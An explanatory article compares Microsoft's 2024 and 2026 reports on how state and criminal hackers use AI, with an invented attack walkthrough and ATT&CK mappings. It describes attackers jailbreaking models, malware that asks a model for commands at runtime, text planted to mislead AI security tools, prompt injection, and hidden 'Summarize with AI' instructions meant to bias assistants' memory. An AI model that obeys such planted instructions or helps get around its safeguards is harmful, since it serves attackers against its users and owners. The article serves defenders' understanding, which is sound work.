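# How Microsoft's March 2026 report on attackers' use of AI compares with its February 2024 findings on state hackers

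## What are the two reports, and what are the stages of a cyberattack?

Language models are AI systems that produce text or code in reply to written requests; ChatGPT runs on one. By 2023, some state-backed hacking groups, which work for a government or in line with its aims, were trying them out. It is hard to tell how much the models help, because attackers do not publish their methods. Most of the evidence comes from companies that run the models or defend the computers under attack. Microsoft does both, and it has published two broad reports on what it saw. In February 2024, it reported that five state-backed groups were experimenting with the models, with limited results. In March 2026, it reported that attackers were using AI at every stage of an attack, while people still chose the targets and made the decisions.

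### The two reports

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft published *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* on its security blog. "Threat actor" is the security industry's term for an attacker, whether a person or a group. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a Microsoft partner, published a shorter companion post the same day, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*.

Both posts are based on the same investigation. Microsoft's analysts started with groups they already tracked, collected activity from the servers and other infrastructure those groups used, and passed it to OpenAI, which closed the accounts it could tie to the groups. This method was good at catching attackers Microsoft already knew who used models run by OpenAI, but it would probably have missed an unknown group, or a known one running a model on its own computers. Microsoft's post profiles five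 groups, which it calls a sample, and ends with a list of nine kinds of misuse that Microsoft offered to other defenders as a common vocabulary.

The second report, *AI as tradecraft*, came out on 6 March 2026 under Microsoft's name alone. ("Tradecraft" here means an attacker's working methods.) Microsoft organized it by the stages of an attack and used groups as examples. Most of the examples involve two North Korean groups, largely through the fake IT worker scheme, in which North Koreans take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money and gain access.

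Microsoft has since added a note headed "March 2026 update" to the top of the 2024 page, directing readers to the newer report. The note describes the 2026 report as new research and does not correct or withdraw anything in the older text.

### Who does the watching, and how the groups get their names

Both reports draw on Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the company's team for tracking attackers. Microsoft (2023) said the team included analysts, data scientists, specialists in geopolitics and disinformation, and penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weak points. The team was then tracking more than 300 groups, including 160 it classed as state groups.

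The team works mostly from what Microsoft's own products record. In its *Digital Defense Report* of October 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that it receives more than 165 trillion security signals and screens 5.2 billion emails a day. These records show a great deal about what reaches customers' machines, but much less about what attackers do on their own computers, such as typing a request into another company's model. Microsoft may see the finished email and have to guess whether a model wrote it.

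Since April 2023, Microsoft has named hacking groups after weather. The second word in each name indicates the country Microsoft believes the group comes from, or its motive, and the first word distinguishes it from others in the same category. Blizzard means Russia, Typhoon means China, Sandstorm means Iran and Sleet means North Korea, while Tempest means the group is financially motivated. The five groups in the 2024 report were Forest Blizzard, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon, Crimson Sandstorm and Emerald Sleet.

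A family name records a judgement by Microsoft's analysts. When they notice a cluster of activity that they cannot yet place, they label it Storm plus a four-digit number. Before giving it a full name, they want to know the group's infrastructure, tools, victims and motive, and to have high confidence about who or what is behind it. Some clusters never get a full name. Microsoft sometimes links a Storm cluster to a country, and its current naming guide lists Storm-0940 under China.

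The same guide gives the earlier names of the two North Korean groups that dominate the 2026 report. Jasper Sleet was previously called Storm-0287, and Coral Sleet was Storm-1877. A new name of this kind reflects a change in what Microsoft knows about a group, which may have been doing the same things all along.

Other security firms have their own names for the same groups. Microsoft links Forest Blizzard to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence and used to call it STRONTIUM, while other firms call it Fancy Bear or APT28. These different names caused enough confusion that Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike began matching up their lists. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* describes the project.

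### One attack from start to finish

Defenders describe an attack as a series of stages, called the attack lifecycle. They usually refer to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its main headings, called tactics, are an attacker's goals at given moments, and IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* notes that they correspond closely to the stages of an attack. The security firm Palo Alto Networks explains the tactics in plain words, describing "discovery", for instance, as "Figure out your environment". The catalogue had 14 tactics for attacks on ordinary company networks until April 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15, because MITRE split the tactic for avoiding defences into one for hiding and one for disabling the defences.

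A newcomer doesn't need all fifteen headings, and an invented case shows the work better. Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a 300-person firm in western Norway that makes pumps for fishing boats. Nobody in the group speaks Norwegian.

The attack starts with reconnaissance. The attacker reads the firm's website, the trade press and the staff's public profiles, and learns that a clerk in accounts deals every week with a supplier in Bergen. Most of the material is useless, so it takes research skill to work out which of 300 people is worth writing to, and about what.

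Next the group prepares its equipment, a stage that ATT&CK calls resource development. It registers a web address that resembles the supplier's and rents servers from which to control the attack. Someone has to keep those servers running for weeks without leaving a trail back to the group. The group also has to write or adapt malware, which is software made to harm, spy on or control a victim's computer. Coding is a different skill from running servers, and often a different person does it.

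The next stage is initial access, when the attacker first gets into the victim's systems. The group uses phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Phishing aimed at a chosen person, like the clerk here, is called spear-phishing. This stage takes skill in writing fluently. The message has to be in good Norwegian and sound like a supplier who has written many times before and is mildly annoyed about an invoice, because one odd phrase could make the clerk phone to check.

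The clerk opens the file, and the post-compromise work begins, meaning everything an attacker does after getting in. The malware has to run, send data back to the group's servers and keep working after a restart. It worked on the group's test machine but fails on the clerk's, so the group needs the coder again, this time to find a fault on a computer the group has never seen.

The malware is now working, but a clerk's computer holds little worth stealing, so the group must find out what else is on the network, get higher permissions and move from machine to machine. ATT&CK lists these steps separately, but they all require much the same skill in making sense of an unfamiliar network. The attackers see machine names that an administrator chose years ago and try to work out which machine holds the pump designs and which holds the backups. Wrong guesses waste time, and some set off alarms.

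Suppose they find the right server, with 400,000 files on it. Copying everything would take days and might attract attention. So they have to sort through files in a language none of them reads and decide which would hurt the firm most if made public. Then they send the chosen files out, which ATT&CK calls exfiltration.

The last stage is impact. For this group, that means demanding a ransom and negotiating over it. The attackers have to judge how much a pump maker can pay and whether it is bluffing when it says it has no insurance. A spy agency would skip this stage and would probably prefer that the firm never noticed anything.

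Real attacks vary a good deal from this sequence. Attackers return to earlier stages when something fails, and not all of them get in by email. In the fake IT worker scheme, the victim gives the attacker access by hiring them, so the attacker has to write a convincing application and get through the interview. After that, the worker has to do the job passably well.

Even so, the list of skills is realistic. When the US Department of Justice announced charges against officers of Russian military intelligence, it alleged that three named members of Unit 26165, along with others it could not identify, researched victims, sent spear-phishing emails, compiled malware and monitored the servers that controlled it. These tasks cover most of the first half of the attack on the pump maker, and a single military unit allegedly did them all.

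Criminals can also pay others to carry out parts of an attack. Microsoft's October 2026 report describes cybercrime as an economy of specialists, in which some groups sell access to networks they have already entered and others supply malware or steal passwords. The group in the example could have bought access to the pump maker's network instead of writing anything in Norwegian.

### Acceleration, skill replacement and reliance

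"Attackers use AI" could describe almost any change to the story above, from trivial to drastic. Three measures help distinguish these changes.

Acceleration means that AI does faster or more cheaply what the attacker could already do. For example, a group's experienced coder might have a model write the routine parts of a script and finish an afternoon's work in twenty minutes. The group works faster but gains no new abilities, since the coder could still write the script without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this pattern, in which attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

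Skill replacement means that AI does something the attacker could not do and would otherwise have needed a trained person for. Using a model to write the Norwegian email is a clear case. Yet the group may barely depend on the model, since it could hire a translator, pick a firm in another country, or write in English, which a Norwegian accounts clerk very likely reads. Losing the model might delay the group by a few days.

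Reliance is how much of an attacker's work would stop or slow without AI. It can be high even where AI has replaced no skill. For example, five fluent scammers might each be able to keep up fake correspondence with two victims by hand, or with 40 if a model drafts the replies. They could write every message themselves, but without the model they would go from 200 victims in total to 10.

Skill replacement is the hardest of these to judge, because it depends on what the attacker would otherwise have used. OpenAI set a demanding baseline in 2024 when it asked what its GPT-4 model added "beyond what is already achievable with publicly available, non-AI powered tools". By that standard, a model that talks a beginner through a job that free software already does has added very little, though the beginner might think it added more. Where the skill is for sale, as it often is among criminals, AI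 may mostly be replacing something the attacker would have bought, not learned.

Microsoft's 2026 report distinguishes AI as an "accelerator" from AI as a "weapon", rather than separating acceleration from skill replacement. It says that AI reduces "the time and expertise required" for post-compromise work. Reducing the time is acceleration and reducing the expertise is at least partly skill replacement, but the phrase doesn't indicate how much of each is involved.

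The measures also require different evidence. To show acceleration, an analyst needs to compare the same group's pace before and after it started using AI. To show skill replacement, the analyst needs to know what the group's members could do without AI, which outsiders rarely know. The best evidence of reliance would be how a group performed after losing access to AI. OpenAI closed five groups' accounts in February 2024, but both companies published at the time of the closures, too early to record what the groups did next.

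## What did Microsoft and OpenAI find in February 2024?

Microsoft and OpenAI started with known groups and traced them to their OpenAI accounts, so they knew who the users were. The companies published only a short summary of what each group asked for, without the number of accounts or requests or the names of the models used. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to give more information to SC Media, a trade publication.

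### What the five groups asked for

Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, down to specific technical parameters. Microsoft thought these questions might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. If so, they had little to do with hacking. The group also wanted help writing basic scripts to automate routine work such as handling files or picking out data. Microsoft's analysts thought the group was exploring what a new technology could do.

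In 2023, the North Korean group Emerald Sleet posed as universities and non-profits and wrote to experts on North Korea, often hoping for replies that would reveal their views on foreign policy. Microsoft saw it use AI models in ways that fitted this work, asking them to identify think tanks, government bodies and experts concerned with defence or North Korea's nuclear programme, and to draft text that was probably for spear-phishing. It also asked models to explain security flaws that were already public, including Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool, which is a much less demanding task than finding new ones.

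Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, had models write phishing emails. One posed as a message from an international development agency, and another tried to draw prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. The group also asked for code to collect data from web pages, run tasks when a user signs in and send information out of a computer by email. Earlier research had found that the group's malware communicated by email. The group also built malware with .NET, a Microsoft programming platform, and asked the models for help with that too. So it seems to have wanted help with the kind of software it was already making, which is about as close as the 2024 profiles come to evidence of acceleration. Microsoft said the group was also "attempting" to get help with avoiding detection and turning off antivirus software, but did not report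 whether the models provided it.

Charcoal Typhoon is one of two Chinese groups in the sample. It mostly targets organizations in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal, and is interested in people anywhere who oppose China's policies. It used models to research technologies and vulnerabilities, write and improve scripts, understand off-the-shelf security tools, and translate or draft messages that could help it manipulate targets. Microsoft also recorded requests about advanced commands and deeper access to a system, which it considered typical of what attackers do after breaking in. These requests are probably the most worrying item in the five profiles, but OpenAI's one-sentence summary of the group doesn't mention them. It lists research on companies and security tools, debugging, scripts and content likely meant for phishing. OpenAI may have counted the commands as scripting,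 or left them out to keep the summary short.

The other Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, has a history of targeting American defence contractors and government agencies. Throughout 2023 it used models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, prominent people, regional politics and other hacking groups. It also used them to translate technical papers and fix coding errors. OpenAI said the group had also researched common ways to hide processes running on a computer.

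Salmon Typhoon also asked for help developing code that Microsoft thought could be malicious, and the model refused. This was the only refusal that either company described. Microsoft did not report what the group did next.

### Microsoft's four principles

Few of these requests would look suspicious from an unknown user. Engineering students ask about radar imaging, and journalists look for experts on North Korea. The accounts stood out because of their links to known groups. The four principles Microsoft announced that day for dealing with such users also focus on who the user is. They cover state hacking groups, groups that run long manipulation campaigns, and the criminal syndicates Microsoft tracks.

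- **Identification and action.** When Microsoft detects one of these groups using its own AI services, it will disrupt the activity, for example by disabling accounts or limiting access.
- **Notification.** When it finds a group using another company's AI, it will promptly tell that company and share the relevant data. The other company can then check the findings and act under its own policies.
- **Collaboration.** It will regularly exchange information with others about how these groups use AI.
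- **Transparency.** It will tell the public what use it has detected in its own systems and what it did in response, "as appropriate".

The five cases followed the notification principle almost exactly, with OpenAI as the other company. Microsoft's commitment to act covers only groups it has identified, so a new group could send the same requests without being covered. The main protection against an unknown user is the model's refusal to help, as when it refused Salmon Typhoon's request for code. The transparency principle also gives Microsoft considerable discretion over what to publish.

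### How Microsoft classified the requests

Microsoft labeled each use. The table below matches the groups with shortened versions of those labels. The last column shows whether the label also appears in the list of nine categories at the end of Microsoft's post.

| Use of language models | Forest Blizzard | Emerald Sleet | Crimson Sandstorm | Charcoal Typhoon | Salmon Typhoon | In the list of nine? |
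|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research (reconnaissance) | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social engineering (phishing and similar deception) | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Operational commands | | | | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vulnerability research | | Yes | | | | Yes |
| Avoiding detection | | | Yes | | | Yes |
| Technical translation and explanation | | | | | Yes | No |

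All five groups sought help with scripting, four with research and three with social engineering. The labels cover very different requests, which makes these counts less informative. "Scripting" includes both Forest Blizzard's file handling and Crimson Sandstorm's code for sending data out by email. It also includes the request that the model refused, so a "Yes" in the table means that a group asked for help, whether or not it got any.

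The list of nine had a different purpose. Microsoft based it on the five cases "as well as other potential misuse of AI", so it was partly a forecast. Four of the nine categories appear in no group's profile:

- developing tools, including malware
- crafting payloads, the parts of an attack that do the harm
- getting past security features such as two-factor authentication
- "resource development", which includes modifying tools and planning operations

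Even so, Microsoft's description of Charcoal Typhoon mentions "tooling development", which sounds a lot like the first of these. So the absence of a label is weak evidence that nobody was doing what the label describes.

Two labels, technical translation and operational commands, appear in the profiles but not in the list, and Microsoft did not explain why. Technical translation could perhaps fit under social engineering, since Microsoft's definition of that category mentions translation, but Salmon Typhoon was translating technical papers, not writing to a victim. The omission of operational commands is odder, because Microsoft used that label for Charcoal Typhoon's post-compromise requests and for Salmon Typhoon's interest in concealment and certain file types. The nine listed categories also overlap somewhat, since tool development falls under two of them. The list was a reasonable first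 attempt at a vocabulary, but counts based on it would depend heavily on who sorted the activities.

### What became of the nine categories

Microsoft said it was working with MITRE to add these categories to ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' behaviour, or to ATLAS, a sister catalogue concerned with AI. In November 2023, MITRE (2023) announced that it and Microsoft had expanded ATLAS to cover generative AI, with a focus on the weak points of systems built on models like ChatGPT. Microsoft's nine categories instead covered people using models to attack ordinary computers.

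MITRE added the subject to ATT&CK but did not adopt the list unchanged. On 23 April 2024, ten weeks after Microsoft's post, it released a new version of ATT&CK with a single new entry for attackers' use of generative AI, called "Artificial Intelligence". MITRE cited both Microsoft and OpenAI in the entry and put most of the proposed categories into one paragraph: reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering, vulnerability research, payloads and disguising malicious code.

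MITRE filed the entry under "Obtain Capabilities", alongside malware, exploits and digital certificates. This made AI one more thing that attackers acquire in ATT&CK, and what they do with it mostly belongs under the older headings, so a phishing email written by a model is still classed as phishing. This seems sensible for defenders, since many of the measures against phishing emails are the same whether a person or a model wrote them.

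MITRE went into more detail two years later, when the 28 April 2026 version of ATT&CK added "Query Public AI Services", which is close to Microsoft's research category, and "Generate Content", which is close to social engineering. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) gives two groups as examples. One is Kimsuky, another name for Emerald Sleet, which used models to find think tanks, government organizations and experts to target. The reference list in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that this example comes from Microsoft's February 2024 post, so at least one of the five profiles is in the public catalogue.

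MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) is broader than Microsoft's category because it covers text, images, audio and video, whether people or AI tools produced them, but narrower because it excludes malicious code. That release therefore included no separate AI entries for the scripting, malware and payload categories.

MITRE added more AI techniques on 13 October 2026. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among them. Prompt injection means feeding a model text that gets it to follow an attacker's instructions, so the AI system is the target. It was not one of the nine categories. Microsoft mentioned prompt injection in the introduction to its 2024 post as part of the activity it was reporting, but gave no example of it in any profile.

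MITRE's ATLAS now has related entries too. *Generative AI* describes attackers obtaining models to help with their operations. *Generate Malicious Commands* describes attackers having a model produce commands, and is the closest match to the "operational commands" label that Microsoft left off its list. MITRE's example is malware that Forest Blizzard used in a later campaign.

Microsoft hoped that a shared vocabulary would help defenders track misuse and develop countermeasures. But MITRE acknowledges that the target of an attack usually cannot see the attacker consulting a model, and it advises defenders to concentrate on related stages they can see, such as initial access. The companies that run the models are best placed to use the categories.

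One of those companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried something similar with ATT&CK. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and matched all 13,873 actions they recorded to existing ATT&CK headings. This gives some support to MITRE's decision to keep the old headings, though the researchers had picked accounts with enough detail to make the matching possible. They also found that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI system that carries an attack through many stages and decides what to do next without a person, which Anthropic was discussing with MITRE. Microsoft's nine categories would not have covered such a system either, since they all describe a person using a model for a particular task.

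### What the two companies concluded

Microsoft reached one conclusion about attackers' methods and another about their results. On methods, it wrote that neither it nor OpenAI had yet observed "particularly novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques". This finding is narrow, because a group that used a model to send ten times as many ordinary phishing emails would cause more trouble without doing anything novel.

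Microsoft wrote that the joint research "has not identified significant attacks employing the LLMs [large language models] we monitor closely". It did not define "significant", and the statement covers only the models the two companies were monitoring. Overall, Microsoft thought attackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool".

Microsoft's companion piece that day, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, was less restrained. In it, Arsenault reported "an influx of perfectly written emails" now that attackers had AI, without the language mistakes that often give phishing away, but gave no figures. If the claim was right, models were already making a familiar technique work better, which is compatible with attackers having no new techniques.

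OpenAI wrote that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". It presented this at the top of its post as a finding of the investigation, but further down it based the claim on earlier tests. In those tests, OpenAI and outside cybersecurity experts had found that GPT-4 added little to what attackers could already do with public tools that did not use AI. OpenAI described the five groups' activity as consistent with those results.

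That is fairly weak confirmation. The groups may have asked for basic help because the models could give nothing more, or because the groups had only just started experimenting and had not yet tried anything harder. Neither company reported a comparison of what groups could do with and without a model, so the cases don't show which explanation is right.

The conclusion about capabilities is now out of date. It concerned GPT-4 and the other models OpenAI had in early 2024, and OpenAI limited it to "our current models". By June 2026, Guru and colleagues were describing a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit vulnerabilities nearly as well as the most skilled human researchers.

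## What did Microsoft find in March 2026?

In March 2026 Microsoft described attackers who had made AI part of their daily work, whereas in February 2024 it had described state hackers trying it out as a productivity tool. Most malicious use still consisted of having language models produce text, code or media. Attackers used the models to draft phishing messages, translate, summarize stolen data, write and fix malware, and set up scripts and servers. Microsoft called AI a "force multiplier" in these tasks, meaning that the same people get more done with it. People still decided what an attack was for, whom to target and when to deploy the tools.

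Microsoft thought this mattered most in operations that seek money, where working more efficiently means reaching more victims. Its two main examples, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, both seek money. Five days after the report came out, two of Microsoft's North Korea analysts discussed it on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026) and said these were the groups they had seen adopt AI earliest. One of them, Greg Schlomer, estimated that Jasper Sleet has thousands of operators, in cells that choose their own tools. He thought more bureaucratic groups, such as Jade Sleet, probably couldn't just start experimenting with AI. By late October Microsoft had placed Jade Sleet at the top of a four-stage scale of AI adoption, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026).

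The March examples therefore mostly describe early adopters. Microsoft cautioned that they did not cover every technique it had seen or every attacker using AI.

### Accelerator and weapon

Microsoft distinguished between AI as an accelerator and AI as a weapon but defined neither term. Judging by how it used the term, "accelerator" means that a person carries out the attack and AI makes some step of it quicker or easier.

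"Weapon" is harder to define, but it most naturally means AI that carries out part of the attack itself, such as malware that queries a model for instructions once it is on the clerk's computer. Microsoft described uses like this as early or experimental, so on this reading nearly everything it reported as common practice was acceleration. Its headings make the distinction less clear, though. Microsoft put "From deception to weaponization" in the title of the part on malware development, but in the text underneath it called AI a "development accelerator".

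### Before the attacker gets in

Microsoft first describes how attackers use AI for research. They ask models to explain publicly reported security flaws and how someone might exploit them, which saves a good deal of reading. The only named example is Emerald Sleet's research on the Follina flaw, which Microsoft had already described in 2024. Attackers also ask for advice on tools, including remote access software, programs that disguise code, and cloud services that could host their control servers. This cuts down on comparing products and reading manuals.

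Groups that pose as job applicants or recruiters use models to search job advertisements for the skills, certificates and everyday tools that a real candidate would mention. Microsoft saw the North Korean groups Jasper Sleet, Coral Sleet and Sapphire Sleet using AI to prepare false identities. Without a model, someone would have to read the advertisements and know the trade well enough to tell which details matter.

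Attackers next need websites and servers, and Microsoft described one technique for this stage that does not involve language models. Attackers have used generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of models trained against each other, to invent web addresses that resemble those of real companies. One model learns the patterns in a large collection of real addresses and generates new ones. The other tests whether each address looks genuine, and the first is adjusted until its output is convincing. A person could think up one false address for the pump maker's supplier in a minute, but the technique is useful to attackers who need hundreds and want to replace them as fast as defenders block them. Microsoft did not name a group that does this.

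Attackers use language models to help set up and maintain their servers, including designing hidden connections to victims' machines, configuring software and working out why something isn't responding. This reduces their work, particularly the hours spent on faults. Microsoft said it also lowers the technical barrier for less sophisticated attackers, but its named example is about speed. Coral Sleet used development platforms to put up convincing websites quickly and to test and run its attacks from them.

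For phishing, models write fluently in several languages and imitate a company's internal messages or its suppliers' correspondence. They can also adapt each message to the victim's job title, employer and recent activity, using details the attacker has collected online. This reduces the work of translating, copy-editing and researching each victim. On the podcast, Schlomer pointed out that employers have long taught staff to look for spelling mistakes and odd phrasing, and asked what they should tell people to look for now. Microsoft's written advice was to pay more attention to how a message arrived, how its sender behaves and whether it makes sense in context.

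Microsoft reported that attackers also use AI to create false identities, including names, CVs, cover letters, work portfolios, profile photos and forged identity documents. They can change their voices and overlay another face on the video in live calls, and clone an executive's voice for telephone fraud. Much of this used to require a forger, a photo editor or an accomplice with the right accent. Jasper Sleet, for instance, put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents and disguised their accents in interviews.

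Schlomer said the fake IT worker scheme had been limited partly by the time it took to create a believable fake identity. He thought that with AI, the limit was mainly how many hours a day the workers could spend applying for jobs.

### Keeping up a false role

A fake IT worker who gets hired has to keep up the false identity for months, possibly at several companies at once. Microsoft treated this as a stage of the attack, under persistence and avoiding detection. The workers use models to translate messages and documents, reply to colleagues in a suitable tone, answer technical questions and write bits of code. Models also help them keep the same style across email, chat and documents, so that their English isn't noticeably worse in one than in another.

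With AI, the workers have to do less of the all-day writing in a foreign language themselves. They also need to know less about the job, since Microsoft said that AI helps them meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains".

Honest employees do much of this with AI too, as Microsoft acknowledged, but with different intent. This complicates defenders' work, because developers can train a model to refuse requests for malware, but a request for help with a cover letter looks harmless. Schlomer said on the podcast that the workers are using the models for something the models were designed to do. Microsoft advised companies to treat the scheme as an insider risk and watch for unusual access and misuse of legitimate passwords.

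### Writing malware

Attackers use models to find errors in malware, adapt it to new systems and rewrite it in other programming languages. Microsoft said this lets them update their tools more often "without requiring deep expertise across every stage" of development. A person still directs the work throughout and decides whether to use the result. Microsoft also saw attackers jailbreaking models, which means getting them to give help that their safeguards should refuse.

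Coral Sleet was the main example. Microsoft found traces of AI in its malware, which used green check marks and red crosses to indicate success and failure and had conversational comments explaining what the program was doing. Microsoft told defenders to look for other signs of AI-written code: long names that are overly descriptive, needlessly complex structure, and several different names for the same thing.

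Microsoft's analysts used stronger language on the podcast than Microsoft used in the written report. The host, Sherrod DeGrippo, asked whether attackers were already using malware written entirely by AI, outside of research. "One hundred percent, yeah", answered the other analyst, identified only as Vlad H. According to the report, "end-to-end authoring" remained with the operators. Both can be right if a model writes every line while a person tells it what to write, but someone who read only the report would probably think that people write more of the code themselves.

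Vlad H. also worried about losing a way to identify attackers. He recalled a colleague who could recognize a malware author from how one part of the code was arranged. If a model writes the code, a slightly different request can change its whole style, so a group could change how its malware looks three times a week. An analyst may be able to tell from the check marks and chatty comments that AI was involved, but can learn little from them about who was using it.

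### After the attacker gets in

Microsoft described AI in the post-compromise stages as an "on-demand research assistant". It speeds up work that attackers already do and generally does not introduce new behaviour. Microsoft grouped this work under seven headings that match ATT&CK tactics. It did not list the human tasks separately, so the last column of the table is drawn from its descriptions.

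| Heading | What the attacker wants | What AI contributes | Human work that shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | To learn what is on the network | Summarizes settings and logs, explains unfamiliar systems, points out valuable machines and accounts | Reading raw technical output and looking up unknown products |
| Lateral movement | To get from one machine to others | Analyses how systems connect, suggests which to try first | Mapping the network and choosing a route |
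| Persistence | To keep access over time | Finds methods that suit the victim's systems, helps adapt them to look ordinary | Research and adjustment for each victim |
| Privilege escalation | To get higher permissions | Analyses accounts and permissions, explains why an attempt failed | Trial and error |
| Collection | To find data worth stealing | Turns a general aim into specific searches, summarizes files and emails | Reading through the files |
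| Exfiltration | To get the data out | Helps pick the most valuable part and plan a less noticeable transfer | Sorting data and planning the transfer |
| Impact | To profit from the data or do damage | Sorts stolen data by sensitivity, helps set a ransom, drafts demands and answers victims | Valuing the data, writing and negotiating |

In the first four rows, AI mostly helps the attacker understand an unfamiliar network. At the pump maker, the group could give a model the list of machine names and ask which one probably holds the backups, but a person would still have to get into that machine. Microsoft said that in lateral movement, AI speeds up decisions and troubleshooting "rather than automating movement itself". On persistence, it said that attackers were making known methods more reliable and harder to notice, not inventing new ones.

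A model could save attackers a great deal of work in collection and exfiltration, which involve a lot of reading. It could summarize the pump maker's 400,000 files in the attackers' own language and pick out those likely to hurt the firm most, so the group would need to copy only a small selection.

Under "impact", Microsoft said that attackers use AI to analyse stolen data, find the victim's most sensitive points and decide how much to demand, and that they use automated chatbots to handle messages from victims. The following month, Microsoft said in *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) that AI in some cases automates the ransom negotiation itself. Neither post describes a particular negotiation or its outcome.

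Microsoft did not name a group under any of the seven headings, referring only to "threat actors." CyberScoop's news story on the report, *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes*, attributed these uses to North Korean groups, but that attribution goes beyond what Microsoft wrote.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and adjusting to results without a new human request each time. Microsoft reported early experiments with agents by attackers but had not yet seen large-scale use. It thought agents could eventually refine phishing campaigns, test and repair servers, maintain access to victims' systems and watch public sources for new opportunities, with only occasional human involvement.

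Microsoft said the main obstacles were reliability and operational risk. It did not elaborate, but an agent in the pump maker's network might misread a machine name, try the same failed login fifty times and set off an alarm while the attackers were asleep. Mistakes are less risky during preparation, because a broken website on the attacker's own server alerts nobody. The clearest use of agents in the report was for preparation, with Coral Sleet using them to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malware.

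The analysts on the podcast differed somewhat on how far this had progressed. Vlad H. said that in the previous three months models had become able to explore several ways of solving a problem and reach the goal without constant guidance. When DeGrippo asked whether the past two months of North Korean activity looked materially different from that of two years earlier, Schlomer said it was "still pretty early", but that he expected to answer "absolutely" in six months.

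In early April Microsoft still wrote that attacks typically had a "human-in-the-loop" and that autonomous AI was not running the campaigns. But in October, Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that a Chinese state-backed group had used an AI hacking framework in a campaign against organizations around the world.

### Malware that calls a model while running

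Most malware carries its own instructions, so defenders who capture a copy can study it and learn to recognize other copies. Some newer malware sends a request to a language model after reaching the victim's computer and acts on the reply, so part of its code does not exist until it is needed. The report said such malware could adapt to the machine it was on, change its functions on demand and give security software fewer fixed features to look for. But Microsoft considered these efforts "experimental and uneven", limited by unreliable answers, delays and operational risk.

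Microsoft referred to public reporting on such malware but did not describe a case. The best-known account from the months before is the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) by Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team for tracking attackers. It lists five malware families (sets of related malicious programs) with new AI features. Google had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

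FRUITSHELL, one of the three, gives an attacker remote control of a computer and does not appear to call a model. It contains text intended to mislead AI-based security tools that examine it. QUIETVAULT steals developers' login credentials and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for more secrets.

The other one in real use was PROMPTSTEAL. Google found the Russian group APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, using it against Ukraine in June 2025. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, for commands that collect information about the computer and copy documents. It then runs the commands and sends the results to the attackers.

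Ukraine's computer emergency team calls the same malware LAMEHUG. In SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon* (2026), Vincenzo Iozzo, who heads the security firm SlashID, described it as making decisions in real time while moving through a network. Google's account is more modest. The requests Google published are for fairly ordinary commands to list and copy information, which a programmer could have written into the malware beforehand.

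PROMPTSTEAL also illustrates the limits that Microsoft mentioned. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it runs whatever the model sends back without checking it. If a command is wrong, that part of the theft fails, and there may be nobody watching to correct it. The malware also has to log in to an outside service, probably with stolen credentials, so it can stop working if the service cuts it off.

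Both experimental families were more ambitious. PROMPTLOCK was a proof of concept for ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. It used a model to write the code for searching, stealing and encrypting files while it was running. PROMPTFLUX was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code to get past antivirus software, hourly in one version. In the copies Google examined, the author had switched off some unfinished features, and the malware could not yet break into a computer or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

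Google's summary, published four months before Microsoft's, sounded more alarmed, announcing a "new operational phase" of AI abuse. But Google also called the technique nascent. It listed only a few malware families that call AI models, and only two of them were in real use, which fits Microsoft's description reasonably well.

### AI systems as targets

Microsoft also saw attackers targeting the AI systems that companies use. Some used prompt injection to change a system's answers or make it do something its owner didn't intend. Others were exploring plugins and connected services as an indirect route to a company's data.

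In February 2026, Microsoft had reported that legitimate businesses were using a related trick, hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a visitor clicked, the instructions were meant to make the visitor's AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. It had seen the method used only for marketing, but warned in March that attackers could use it to influence decisions or spread propaganda.

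### Closing the fake workers' accounts

Microsoft said it had identified and disrupted thousands of accounts linked to fake IT workers, but did not specify what kind of accounts they were or when it had acted. In a June 2025 post, *Jasper Sleet*, Microsoft reported suspending 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that the workers had created. The March figure may include these. A worker whose email account is suspended loses a contact address and perhaps some job applications, but the suspension does not by itself cut off access to the language model. In February 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had closed the accounts that the five groups used to reach its models.

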